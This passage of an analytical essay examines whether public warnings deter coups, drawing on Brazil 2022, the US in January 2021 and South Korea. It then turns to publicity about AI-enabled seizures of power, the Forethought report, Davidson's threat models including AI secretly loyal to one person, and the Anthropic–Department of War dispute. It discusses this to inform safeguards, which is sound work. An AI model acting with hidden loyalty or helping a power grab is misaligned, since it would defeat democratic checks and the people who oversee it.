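Warnings in Brazil reached the army's commanders more directly. President Jair Bolsonaro had claimed for years, without evidence, that electronic voting machines would be used to cheat him. In July 2022 he repeated this to foreign ambassadors, and the next day the US embassy publicly expressed confidence in Brazil's elections. On 11 August crowds gathered at the University of São Paulo's law school to hear a letter defending democracy read aloud. Nearly a million people had signed it, including bankers and industrialists whose support any new regime would have wanted.

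The US government also sent private messages. Reuters reported in 2022 that CIA director William Burns had visited Brasília the previous year and told senior officials that Bolsonaro should stop undermining confidence in the vote. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2023 that the Biden administration kept pressing Brazilian politicians and generals to respect the result. Reuters named Augusto Heleno, Bolsonaro's security adviser, as one of the officials who heard Burns's message. Heleno denied the account, and Brazil's Supreme Court later convicted him of taking part in the coup plot. If Reuters was right, the message reached one of the plotters, which is the danger of private briefings.

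Bolsonaro narrowly lost the election on 30 October 2022, and foreign governments recognised the result almost immediately. In November his party asked the electoral court to throw out votes from older machines. The court's president, Alexandre de Moraes, fined the party about 23 million reais for bringing the request in bad faith and rejected it, which closed the main legal route to overturning the result.

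In December Bolsonaro talked to the heads of the armed forces about draft decrees for overturning the election. The army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and the air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, later testified that they had refused to take part. They said the navy commander, Almir Garnier, had offered his forces. Baptista Júnior said that Freire Gomes had told Bolsonaro he might have to arrest him, but Freire Gomes remembered only explaining the legal consequences.

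In September 2025 the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro by four votes to one and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. Garnier received 24 years. The court found that the criminal organisation had operated from July 2021 until January 2023, when Bolsonaro's supporters stormed government buildings in Brasília.

The plot began around the time of Burns's visit, more than a year before the public letter, and continued through all the warnings. The warnings did not deter Bolsonaro. They also do not appear to have hurried him, since he approached the commanders only after losing the election.

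It is harder to say whether the warnings influenced Freire Gomes. The two commanders who refused mainly cited the law, though officers who obeyed the law have an obvious reason to say so in court. But Brazil's armed forces value American training and equipment, and they could see from other countries' prompt recognition of the result that a new regime would be isolated. The American message also gave commanders a private reason to refuse even if they disliked the election's winner. It probably helped, though Garnier heard much the same message from the same government and apparently ignored it.

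### The defence secretaries' letter

On 3 January 2021 the *Washington Post* published a letter from all ten living former US defence secretaries. President Donald Trump was still trying to overturn his election defeat, and his former national security adviser Michael Flynn had suggested that Trump could use the military to rerun the vote in some states. The former secretaries wrote that involving the armed forces in an election dispute would be dangerous, unlawful and unconstitutional, and that officials who did so might face prosecution. They addressed the acting defence secretary, Christopher Miller, by name.

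This warning avoided most of the weaknesses of the South Korean one. The signatories had served presidents of both parties, they described a single forbidden act, and they addressed the people who would have had to carry it out. The armed forces took no part in trying to overturn the election. They probably wouldn't have taken part even without the warning, since General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said for months that the military had no role in deciding elections.

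But the same concern may have slowed the defence of Congress. On 4 January Miller barred the District of Columbia's National Guard from carrying weapons or wearing body armour without his personal approval, and restricted physical contact with protesters. Two days later Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol. The Capitol Police chief asked the Guard's commander, William Walker, for help at 1:49 p.m., and Walker later testified that he received permission to send his troops at 5:08 p.m., more than three hours later.

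Miller told a House committee in May 2021 that fears of a military coup, and "hysteria about them", influenced his decisions about using troops. The Pentagon's inspector general also recorded him citing the former secretaries' letter. This is good evidence that the warnings affected him, though he was defending himself against criticism and had a reason to share the blame.

The evidence about the three-hour delay is mixed. Walker testified that Army leaders worried during a call that afternoon about how uniformed troops at the Capitol would look, but the generals concerned disputed his account. The inspector general concluded that defence officials had acted reasonably. The House committee that investigated the attack found that civilian leaders had probably miscommunicated and that nobody had delayed intentionally, but it accepted that some officials had feared an illegal order from Trump.

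Officials were also reacting to criticism of the troops and low-flying helicopters sent against protesters in Washington in June 2020, and the city's mayor had asked for only a limited Guard presence. The fear of appearing to take sides probably influenced the restrictions of 4 January more than it delayed the decision once the attack had started. Those restrictions still affected the response, because they left the Guard equipped to direct traffic when the request came.

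The letter told officials what the military must never do, but not what it still had to do if someone attacked the legislature. Guidance on armed robots could have the same gap. A rule that always keeps them away from parliament would stop a president from using them to close it, but might also prevent them from protecting it from a mob. A better rule would let the speaker of the parliament request protection, much as South Korea's new law lets its Speaker approve the entry of troops.

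### What voters do with a warning

Experiments can show whether a warning changes behaviour, because researchers decide at random who receives it. Most of them study ordinary voters.

The best known is *Democracy in America?*, published by Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik in 2020. They asked 1,691 Americans to choose between pairs of invented candidates who differed in party, policies and personal background. Some candidates also held an undemocratic position, such as ignoring unfavourable court rulings or closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party. On average, an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's vote by 11.7%. When the two candidates belonged to different parties and disagreed about policy, as in real elections, the penalty fell to 3.5%. A candidate who would otherwise have won 55% of the vote would lose under the larger penalty but still win under the smaller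 one.

Graham and Svolik also studied Montana's 2017 special election for Congress. The day before the election, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare them with people who voted after the news. Voters seemed to punish Gianforte substantially only in politically moderate areas, and he won.

These people already knew what the candidates had done, so ignorance doesn't explain their tolerance. A publicity campaign that only informed voters about robots might therefore achieve little if their own party's president was buying the robots. A 2025 study by Natasha Wunsch, Marc Jacob and Laurenz Derksen found a different obstacle in a similar experiment in Poland. People less attached to liberal democratic norms, such as checks on the government, tolerated violations more readily, while those strongly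 attached to them punished violations more, even when their own party was responsible. To persuade some voters that anything is wrong, a campaign would first have to explain why it matters who commands the robots.

A larger experiment is more encouraging. Jan Voelkel and colleagues tested 25 short treatments on 32,059 Americans in a study published in *Science* in 2024. Showing people what happens when democracies collapse was among the most effective ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices. The best treatments reduced it by roughly six points on a 100-point scale. That is a useful effect for a few minutes of material, but the study measured survey answers, and few respondents will ever have to decide whether to block a street.

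The other highly effective approach was to correct people's mistaken beliefs about their opponents. In a 2023 study, Alia Braley and colleagues surveyed 1,973 Americans and found that people were more willing to break democratic norms if they believed the other party would. In two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, the researchers told people that their opponents were more committed to democracy than the participants had assumed. The participants then became more committed to democracy themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke its norms.

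If reassuring people about the other side makes them more democratic, telling them that the other side is plotting may make them less so. The claim that one particular party will use robots to end elections could persuade its opponents to get control of the robots first. Campaigners can reduce this risk by presenting safeguards as limits on every future president, including one they support.

These experiments also provide little evidence about coups, which a fairly small number of people can stop. One army commander who has decided in advance to refuse might matter more than a six-point shift among voters. Surveys of the public can't show how the few people able to stop a coup would behave.

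### False alarms and accusations against the warners

South Koreans who warned of martial law correctly predicted it but got nearly every date wrong. In September 2024, the Democratic Party's campaign included a prediction that Yoon would probably declare it on Armed Forces Day, 1 October, as The Asia Business Daily's *Military Day Martial Law Likely to Be Declared* reported, but he didn't declare it that day. He declared it on 3 December. Two days later, Kim Min-seok said he was "100 percent certain" of a second declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Lawmaker says he's '100 percent certain' of second martial law declaration* (2024). There was no second declaration, though his warning might have made people more watchful at a dangerous moment.

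Even a skilled warner will raise many false alarms, because coups are rare. Suppose a country has a 1% chance of an attempt each year, and a warner notices 80% of real plots but also raises a false alarm in 10% of quiet years. The chance that a given warning is true is then 0.008/(0.008 + 0.099), or about 7%. Ignoring the warnings could still be a terrible mistake. At these odds, it makes sense for defenders to take simple precautions, such as agreeing how to summon legislators at night, but not to arrest a defence minister.

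False alarms can lead to deaths by making people trust warnings less. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false warnings. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher when the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. Tornadoes strike the same regions every year, so people there have far more chances to lose trust in warnings than voters have with coups. But a long campaign of warnings about robots could also wear down trust.

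A warning that gives a precise date is easier to act on, but it is also easier to discredit if nothing happens by then. Tying the warning to a visible event avoids this problem.

Partisanship makes these problems worse. In South Korea the warnings came from the party that also wanted to impeach Yoon, so its opponents could dismiss them as part of that effort. Han could demand proof partly because no neutral body had looked into the claims. He was later on the list of people the soldiers were to arrest. A joint inquiry in September might have given members of his party more reason to go to the Assembly in December, or it might have stalled in partisan arguments.

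People who correctly warn of a power grab can still face accusations afterward. The Asia Business Daily's *Dismissed Kim Hyuntae Claims "Democratic Party Knew of Martial Law in Advance"* reports that a former special forces commander, who led troops into the Assembly building, later said the Democratic Party had known about martial law beforehand and carefully prepared its response. He offered this as evidence that Yoon's martial law had been lawful and that the party had fabricated the insurrection. The party had been predicting martial law for months, which helped make his story sound plausible. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) reports that hundreds of Yoon's supporters protested against his conviction and that the leader of his party openly endorsed his reasons for declaring martial law.

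A president can also make such accusations before an attempt, as Marcos did when he accused Aquino's party of plotting with communists. Officers who meet privately to discuss which orders they would refuse are especially vulnerable to these accusations, because their meeting looks like a conspiracy. Discussing the question in an official course on military law, with a written record that the legislature can inspect, would be safer.

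### The audiences that mattered

In all three countries the outcome depended on far fewer people than the warnings reached. South Korea needed 151 lawmakers in one room. In Brazil, two commanders' refusal probably mattered more than the million signatures, although the signatures may have strengthened their resolve. In Washington, a handful of civilian leaders and generals decided how the Guard could respond. Voters matter before an attempt, when a legislature is choosing whether to restrict armed robots, and afterward, when courts need public support to punish it. They can seldom do much in its first hours unless they live nearby, as the crowds in Seoul did.

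None of these audiences needed to know the exact date. If Lee's warning helped, it was because he identified how Yoon might try to prevent a vote. Officers in Brazil learned from the American messages what consequences they would face for supporting a coup. The former defence secretaries named an act and a penalty, but Miller still had to work out for himself how far caution should go. Warning particular people about what they may have to do seems to help more than warning everyone that something terrible is coming.

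The South Korean and Brazilian cases may also make late warnings look more useful than they would be in a country with many robots. Lawmakers in Seoul had time to vote because soldiers hesitated and citizens could block them. In Brasília, Bolsonaro needed the support of commanders who could refuse. If a president already had enough obedient robots around parliament, lawmakers might be unable to get in and vote even if they received an accurate warning as soon as the attempt began.

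## What has been published about AI and seizures of power since 2025, and what governments have done

The harm a new warning can do depends partly on what would-be autocrats can already read. By late 2026, specialist reports and general news contained a good deal about using AI to seize power. Over the same period, governments bought robots, fought an AI company over limits on military use and removed senior officers. Some of this looks like a rush to act early, but wars, corruption and ordinary politics could also explain it.

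### How public the idea already is

In 2014, the economics commentator Noah Smith warned in a blog post that AI could end "people power", because rulers would stop needing people for their armies and later for their economies. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, traced the basic idea to that post in an interview with Tom Davidson, who worked on the Forethought study.

Forethought's April 2025 report developed this in detail, with scenarios and a long list of safeguards. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, summarised the report for a wider audience in AI Safety Newsletter's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*. Davidson also discussed it on podcasts, including the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). The field was still small. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours counted a few dozen people working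 on the problem and, as of September 2025, knew of only one public grant programme for it, worth $4 million.

The audience grew on 26 January 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "The Adolescence of Technology". Fortune's AI editor called the essay a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). According to The Decoder, Amodei named four technologies that autocracies could use against their own citizens: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice from AI. He wanted democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

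Coverage of the essay mixed this danger with others. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed massive job losses first among Amodei's warnings. A busy legislator could have read about the essay without noticing the argument about soldiers, while a president's security adviser with a professional interest in the subject would have been more likely to find it.

Davidson also gave rough dates in the 80,000 Hours interview. He thought that AI systems secretly loyal to one person could become a serious risk within a couple of years. He expected coups that use an automated military to take longer, because armies would have to adopt the technology first. He also used the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's idea of a point of no return, after which a group is unlikely to be stopped even though it hasn't yet taken full control. Davidson suggested that a gradual takeover might take ten years to complete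 but reach that point after four.

These are guesses, as Davidson acknowledged. But because they are already public, a would-be autocrat would learn little from a new article with an equally vague estimate. He would also learn little from a list of missing safeguards, since Forethought's announcement pointed readers to 15 pages of them. Less is public about the weaknesses of particular systems, such as the controls on one army's robots.

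### What the writers say about publishing

Davidson was most pessimistic about countries that are already autocratic. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he said that the leaders of China and Russia had already completed half or more of the steps to an AI-enabled seizure of total power. He thought that refusing to sell them AI would only delay it, because China would develop its own and sell it to other autocracies. His remaining hope was that other people with some power in those countries would see the danger early, "get ahead of the game" and outmanoeuvre the ruler.

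This counts on deterrence working in the countries where it is probably weakest. A general in Beijing who organised colleagues to keep control of armed robots would look like a plotter, and the ruler can read the same interview. It may still be the best option, since officials who learn of the danger only when the robots arrive will be even less able to act.

Davidson's argument for early action is stronger in democracies. He doubts that most people who seize power planned to from the start. He thinks they take whatever next step brings them a bit more influence, so he wants to change which steps bring influence. For example, if every AI company publishes the rules its systems follow, an executive who wants a system to obey him personally must either disclose this or lie. Lying is risky, so he may pursue some other ambition and never form the intention to seize power.

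Early rules of this kind also avoid much of the deadline effect, because a would-be autocrat gains little by rushing while no one can yet use robots in a coup.

Davidson also argued that people rarely contemplate seizing power in countries where it could never work, because the idea has no use and might get them into trouble if others noticed it. Once AI makes success plausible, more people might think about it. He offered this as a reason not to be reassured by the long absence of coups in rich democracies. It could also be an argument against publicizing the risk, because a persuasive article could presumably prompt some of the same thinking before the technology is ready, especially if it described a takeover as easy.

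Another reason he was cautious about publicity was that the subject could become polarised. He told 80,000 Hours that raising awareness is "unambiguously good" for some causes, but not for this one. He advised people speaking in prominent places not to point at individuals, and to promote safeguards for the many other reasons people might want them. On AXRP he suggested talking about checks and balances, the rule of law and "system integrity" instead of coups.

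The advice fits the experiments in which Americans became less willing to break democratic norms after learning that their opponents respected those norms. But a legislator who hears that a bill will improve "system integrity" may not realise that it decides who could order robots to close parliament. Describing plainly what robots could do, while staying neutral about who might misuse them, would probably keep most of the advice's benefit.

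Forethought says AI companies should ideally publish what their systems can do, how they use them and how they guard against misuse. Where that would endanger national security, companies would publish a redacted version and give the full one to several independent groups, including employees, auditors and legislators from every major party.

In its announcement on the forum LessWrong, Forethought suggests another motive for publicity, which is that fear of coups might persuade the world to slow AI development if fear of rogue AI doesn't. Readers therefore have reason to check whether a writer's enthusiasm for a slowdown has influenced how likely they make coups sound, though this motive doesn't make the warnings less accurate.

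### The case for saying less

None of these writers asks people not to discuss the general idea. 80,000 Hours comes closest, recommending that most people keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly. It says that people who doubt their own judgement on these matters and have nobody to correct it should probably work on something else. It also prefers projects that a power-seeker would struggle to misuse, such as audits of AI systems, over detailed studies of how someone might seize power.

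Its reasons include two already discussed: publicity could give power-seekers ideas, and it could rouse people who stand to gain from concentrated power to fight the safeguards. It adds that publicity could start a scramble, in which people try to take control first because they fear that everyone else is trying to. Unlike the deadline effect, a scramble doesn't depend on fear of a coming safeguard, so it could happen even where nobody expects a new law.

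A commenter under the LessWrong announcement described how leaders who believed the warnings might install their own allies to supervise AI companies, act against people they disliked and speed up the race with China. The commenter called this "food for thought" and didn't endorse it as a prediction. Another participant replied that only one person or small group can win such a contest, so almost everyone would do better to work together to prevent it.

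The reply is right if people judge their chances realistically. Suppose five rivals are equally strong, and each values winning at 1, losing at −1 and a successful agreement to stop everyone at 0. Each has a 20% chance of winning, so joining the scramble for power is worth 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, and all five should prefer the agreement. A rival would prefer the scramble only if he thought his chance of winning was above 50%. Many people in politics are overconfident, and a sitting president who controls the army might be right to think his chances are that good. Safeguards that visibly bind everyone help because they reduce each rival's chance of success and his fear of the others.

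The same discussion shows how publicity could give a would-be autocrat a justification. One participant argued that if a takeover by a person would be only a tenth as bad as a takeover by AI, making a human takeover more likely could be good, provided the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%. Another replied that a human takeover would mostly replace futures in which nobody takes over, and that it would make an AI takeover easier, because someone seizing power against the wishes of most people would have to trust the AI with a great deal. The second argument seems better, but an ambitious executive might remember only the first.

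The best argument for silence is that publication can't be undone, one reader is enough to attempt a coup, and the defenders who read a warning may do nothing, as the French deputies did in 1851. That argument might be decisive if the idea were still secret, but business and political news outlets have already covered it. The argument now applies mainly to details that are still private.

### Looking for signs of hurrying

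If publicity were already making rulers hurry, the effect might appear in robot purchases and purges since April 2025. In the five developments that seem worth examining, officials did not mention the period before robots can replace soldiers and police when they gave their reasons, and prominent news coverage doesn't document a link to it. This is only weak evidence that there is no link, because it doesn't draw on a search of contracts, internal memos or court files, and a ruler who was hurrying would be unlikely to announce it.

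The order of events is more informative, because an article can't cause something that happened before anyone published it.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. It aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo that DefenseScoop reported on in December 2026 in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

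Competition with China and the example of Ukraine are enough to explain this. In August 2023, under President Biden, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years and so offset China's advantage in numbers. That was well before the Forethought report, and a different administration has continued in the same direction.

The command's structure matters whatever the motive for creating it. Forethought suggests either dividing autonomous weapons among many officers or requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of weapons, so that no one person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A unified command could meet this goal if it only trained units and bought equipment, but could undermine it if one commander could direct the whole force.

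Davidson told AXRP that giving a president unchecked command of a robot army would clearly violate the intention of the US Constitution. But the framers didn't have robots in mind, and he wasn't confident that the text would rule it out.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, proposed that officials who claim an army must automate quickly to keep up with China should say what they think China is doing, when it will have which capabilities, and how much automation is needed to match it. Any automation beyond that would need another explanation. Davidson agreed, but warned that if the army automated slowly while private companies built large numbers of robots, the companies might become able to overpower it.

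### Anthropic and the Department of War

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, comes closest to the subject of the warnings. Anthropic had won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It refused to let the department use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

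On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that new AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He later gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept that term. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that today's AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure normally aimed at companies tied to foreign adversaries.

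The department said that it had no interest in either forbidden use. It objected to a private supplier deciding how the armed forces may use something they have bought. Many governments would take that view, particularly just before a war, and the American and Israeli attack on Iran began on 28 February. The administration's hostility to a company that had criticised its AI policies may also have contributed. In March, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures and found that the government had probably retaliated illegally against Anthropic for speaking out. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

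Hegseth ordered the new contract terms 17 days before Amodei's essay appeared, so the essay can't have prompted them. It might have hardened attitudes afterwards, but the two restrictions were enough to cause a conflict by themselves.

The episode does fit 80,000 Hours' warning that safeguards can provoke opposition. A limit that had attracted little public attention became a test of authority within weeks, and the government had other suppliers. Davidson had earlier told AXRP that if the executive demanded AI without restrictions, a handful of competing companies might be in a weak position to refuse.

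Publicity also helped the defenders. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. OpenAI had made its own agreement with the department on the day of the deadline. Within days, after public criticism, it announced an amendment barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. This safeguard is weaker than a law because the next administration or company head can renegotiate a contract.

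### Robots for police and internal security

Robots meant for use against citizens would more likely belong to the police or an internal-security force than to the army. Purchases such as Hangzhou's 15 traffic humanoids are far too small to create such a force, and the machines can't detain anyone, so they are unlikely to be a first step toward replacing police. Officials who buy them usually cite staff shortages or safety, and Chinese cities also have an interest in showing off a national industry.

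Publicity can affect this kind of decision, as it did in San Francisco. In November 2022 the city's board of supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme emergencies, such as a mass shooting. The board reversed the decision a week later, after protests. It had to vote on the proposal because a California law requires local politicians to approve how police use military equipment. Nobody had time to order robots before the reversal, and the police had little reason to try, since they could still use robots for bomb disposal.

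Russia is an example of a more worrying kind of purchase, though it doesn't involve robots. In June 2023 the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched his men towards Moscow, and few soldiers tried to stop them. Within weeks, President Vladimir Putin signed a law letting the National Guard, which answers directly to him, have heavy weapons. This fits the Chinese evidence that police buy control technology soon after unrest. The mutiny had just shown Putin how unreliable the army could be, so he had reason to want a stronger guard regardless of what anyone published about AI.

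### Generals removed in China

China is an obvious place to look for signs of a leader acting early, because it makes most of the world's humanoid robots and Xi Jinping has removed much of the high command. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department. The Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces, had seven members in 2022. After the announcement, only Xi, its chairman, and Zhang Shengmin, who ran its anti-corruption work, remained in good standing.

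The ministry cited serious violations of discipline and law, the usual phrase for corruption. An editorial in the army's newspaper also accused the two generals of undermining Xi's authority over the armed forces. Outside analysts have also suggested factional rivalry, disagreement about how soon the army should be ready to fight over Taiwan, and Xi's wish for control before the 2027 Communist Party congress.

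Publicity about AI is a poor explanation for the timing of the removals. The current wave began in 2023 with the leaders of the missile forces and the defence minister, Li Shangfu. That July, the department that buys the army's equipment asked the public for tips about corrupt purchases going back to 2017. Li had run the department for most of that period. The announcement about Zhang also came two days before Amodei's essay.

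The removals also seem to have slowed weapons purchases. SIPRI reported in December 2025 that the arms revenues of China's largest producers fell by 10% in 2024 because corruption cases had delayed or cancelled major contracts. Revenue at Norinco, which makes the Fuxi humanoid, fell by about 31%. A ruler racing to replace soldiers with robots would presumably try to avoid such disruptions.

Whatever Xi's reasons, the removals are still relevant because they leave him with fewer senior officers who could refuse him or insist on limits to the use of robots. He may also have acted because he felt strong enough to, as Sudduth's research on purges would predict.

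### Officers dismissed in the United States

In February 2025 President Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the head of the navy, Admiral Lisa Franchetti, and the air force's second-in-command, and announced that he would replace the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force. Others dismissed later included the heads of the National Security Agency, in April, and the Defense Intelligence Agency, in August. In April 2026 Hegseth pushed out the army's chief of staff, General Randy George.

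Hegseth has said that he wants commanders who concentrate on fighting, and before taking office he had criticised Brown for supporting diversity policies. Some dismissals had more specific causes. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency was dismissed after the agency contradicted the president with an early assessment that American strikes on Iran in June 2025 had set back its nuclear programme by only a few months. Critics see the dismissals as part of a general demand for personal loyalty. American presidents can legally choose their senior commanders, but they have rarely replaced so many at once.

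The largest group of dismissals came about seven weeks before the Forethought report, so the report didn't cause them. The later dismissals continued an existing pattern, so they need no new explanation.

The replacement of the lawyers bears most directly on soldiers' ability to refuse orders, though it would matter just as much if armed robots didn't exist. Military lawyers advise commanders on whether an order is legal, and Hegseth said he didn't want them to be roadblocks. An officer who doubts an order is in a weaker position if the lawyer owes their job to the person who gave it.

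Within a week, five former defence secretaries asked Congress to hold immediate hearings on the dismissals. They had served presidents of both parties, and one, James Mattis, had served Trump. Their letter named a particular act, as the former secretaries' letter of 2021 had, and it also named a body that could respond.

### Telling hurrying from ordinary rearmament

All five developments would look much the same from a distance if a ruler were hurrying. More specific observations could separate the explanations.

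| What to check | Ordinary rearmament | Hurrying |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the robots | Combat and supply units | A guard or police force that answers to the ruler |
| Where they are based | Borders, war zones and training areas | The capital, with no foreign threat to explain it |
| Who can command them | Many officers in the usual chain | The ruler or a few aides |
| Which tests the government skips | Those that delay weapons needed at the front | Those for machines meant for use at home |
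| What moves the delivery dates | War, budgets and factory output | A bill, court case or election that could restrict the ruler |
| Which officials lose their posts | Those blamed for failures, corruption or policy disputes | Those who could inspect the robots or veto their use |
| Reaction to limits on domestic use | Acceptance, if they cost little in war | Resistance, even when they cost nothing in war |

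These signs differ greatly in strength. A large military budget is clearly much weaker evidence than a small unit with unusual orders. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 2% of governments buying military robots are hurrying. A new drone command might appear in 90% of those cases and in 80% of the others, so seeing one would raise the probability that a government is hurrying only to about 2.2%. If 30% of hurrying governments gave robots to a guard under the ruler's personal command, but only 1% of other governments did, seeing that would raise the probability to 38%.

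Legislators can create some of this evidence by proposing that a court must approve any use of armed robots against people inside the country. A government preparing for war abroad would lose little by agreeing, so stubborn resistance would suggest that it wants the option of using them at home. The Anthropic dispute was a flawed version of this test. The department said that it didn't want the forbidden uses but still refused a contract that ruled them out. However, it could object to a company setting the rules, and that objection would be harder to make against a law passed by Congress.

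Even clear signs of hurrying wouldn't show that publicity was responsible, since a ruler can follow the technology without reading about coups. Investigators would need evidence such as a memo that cites a published warning, an adviser's testimony, or an order moved up days after a legislature scheduled a vote. The timing of the order would suggest that the ruler was trying to act before a deadline, while a memo explaining the idea to a ruler who hadn't considered it would suggest that the published warning gave the ruler the idea. Auditors and courts are most likely to find such documents, but usually only after a scandal or failed coup gives them access to the files.
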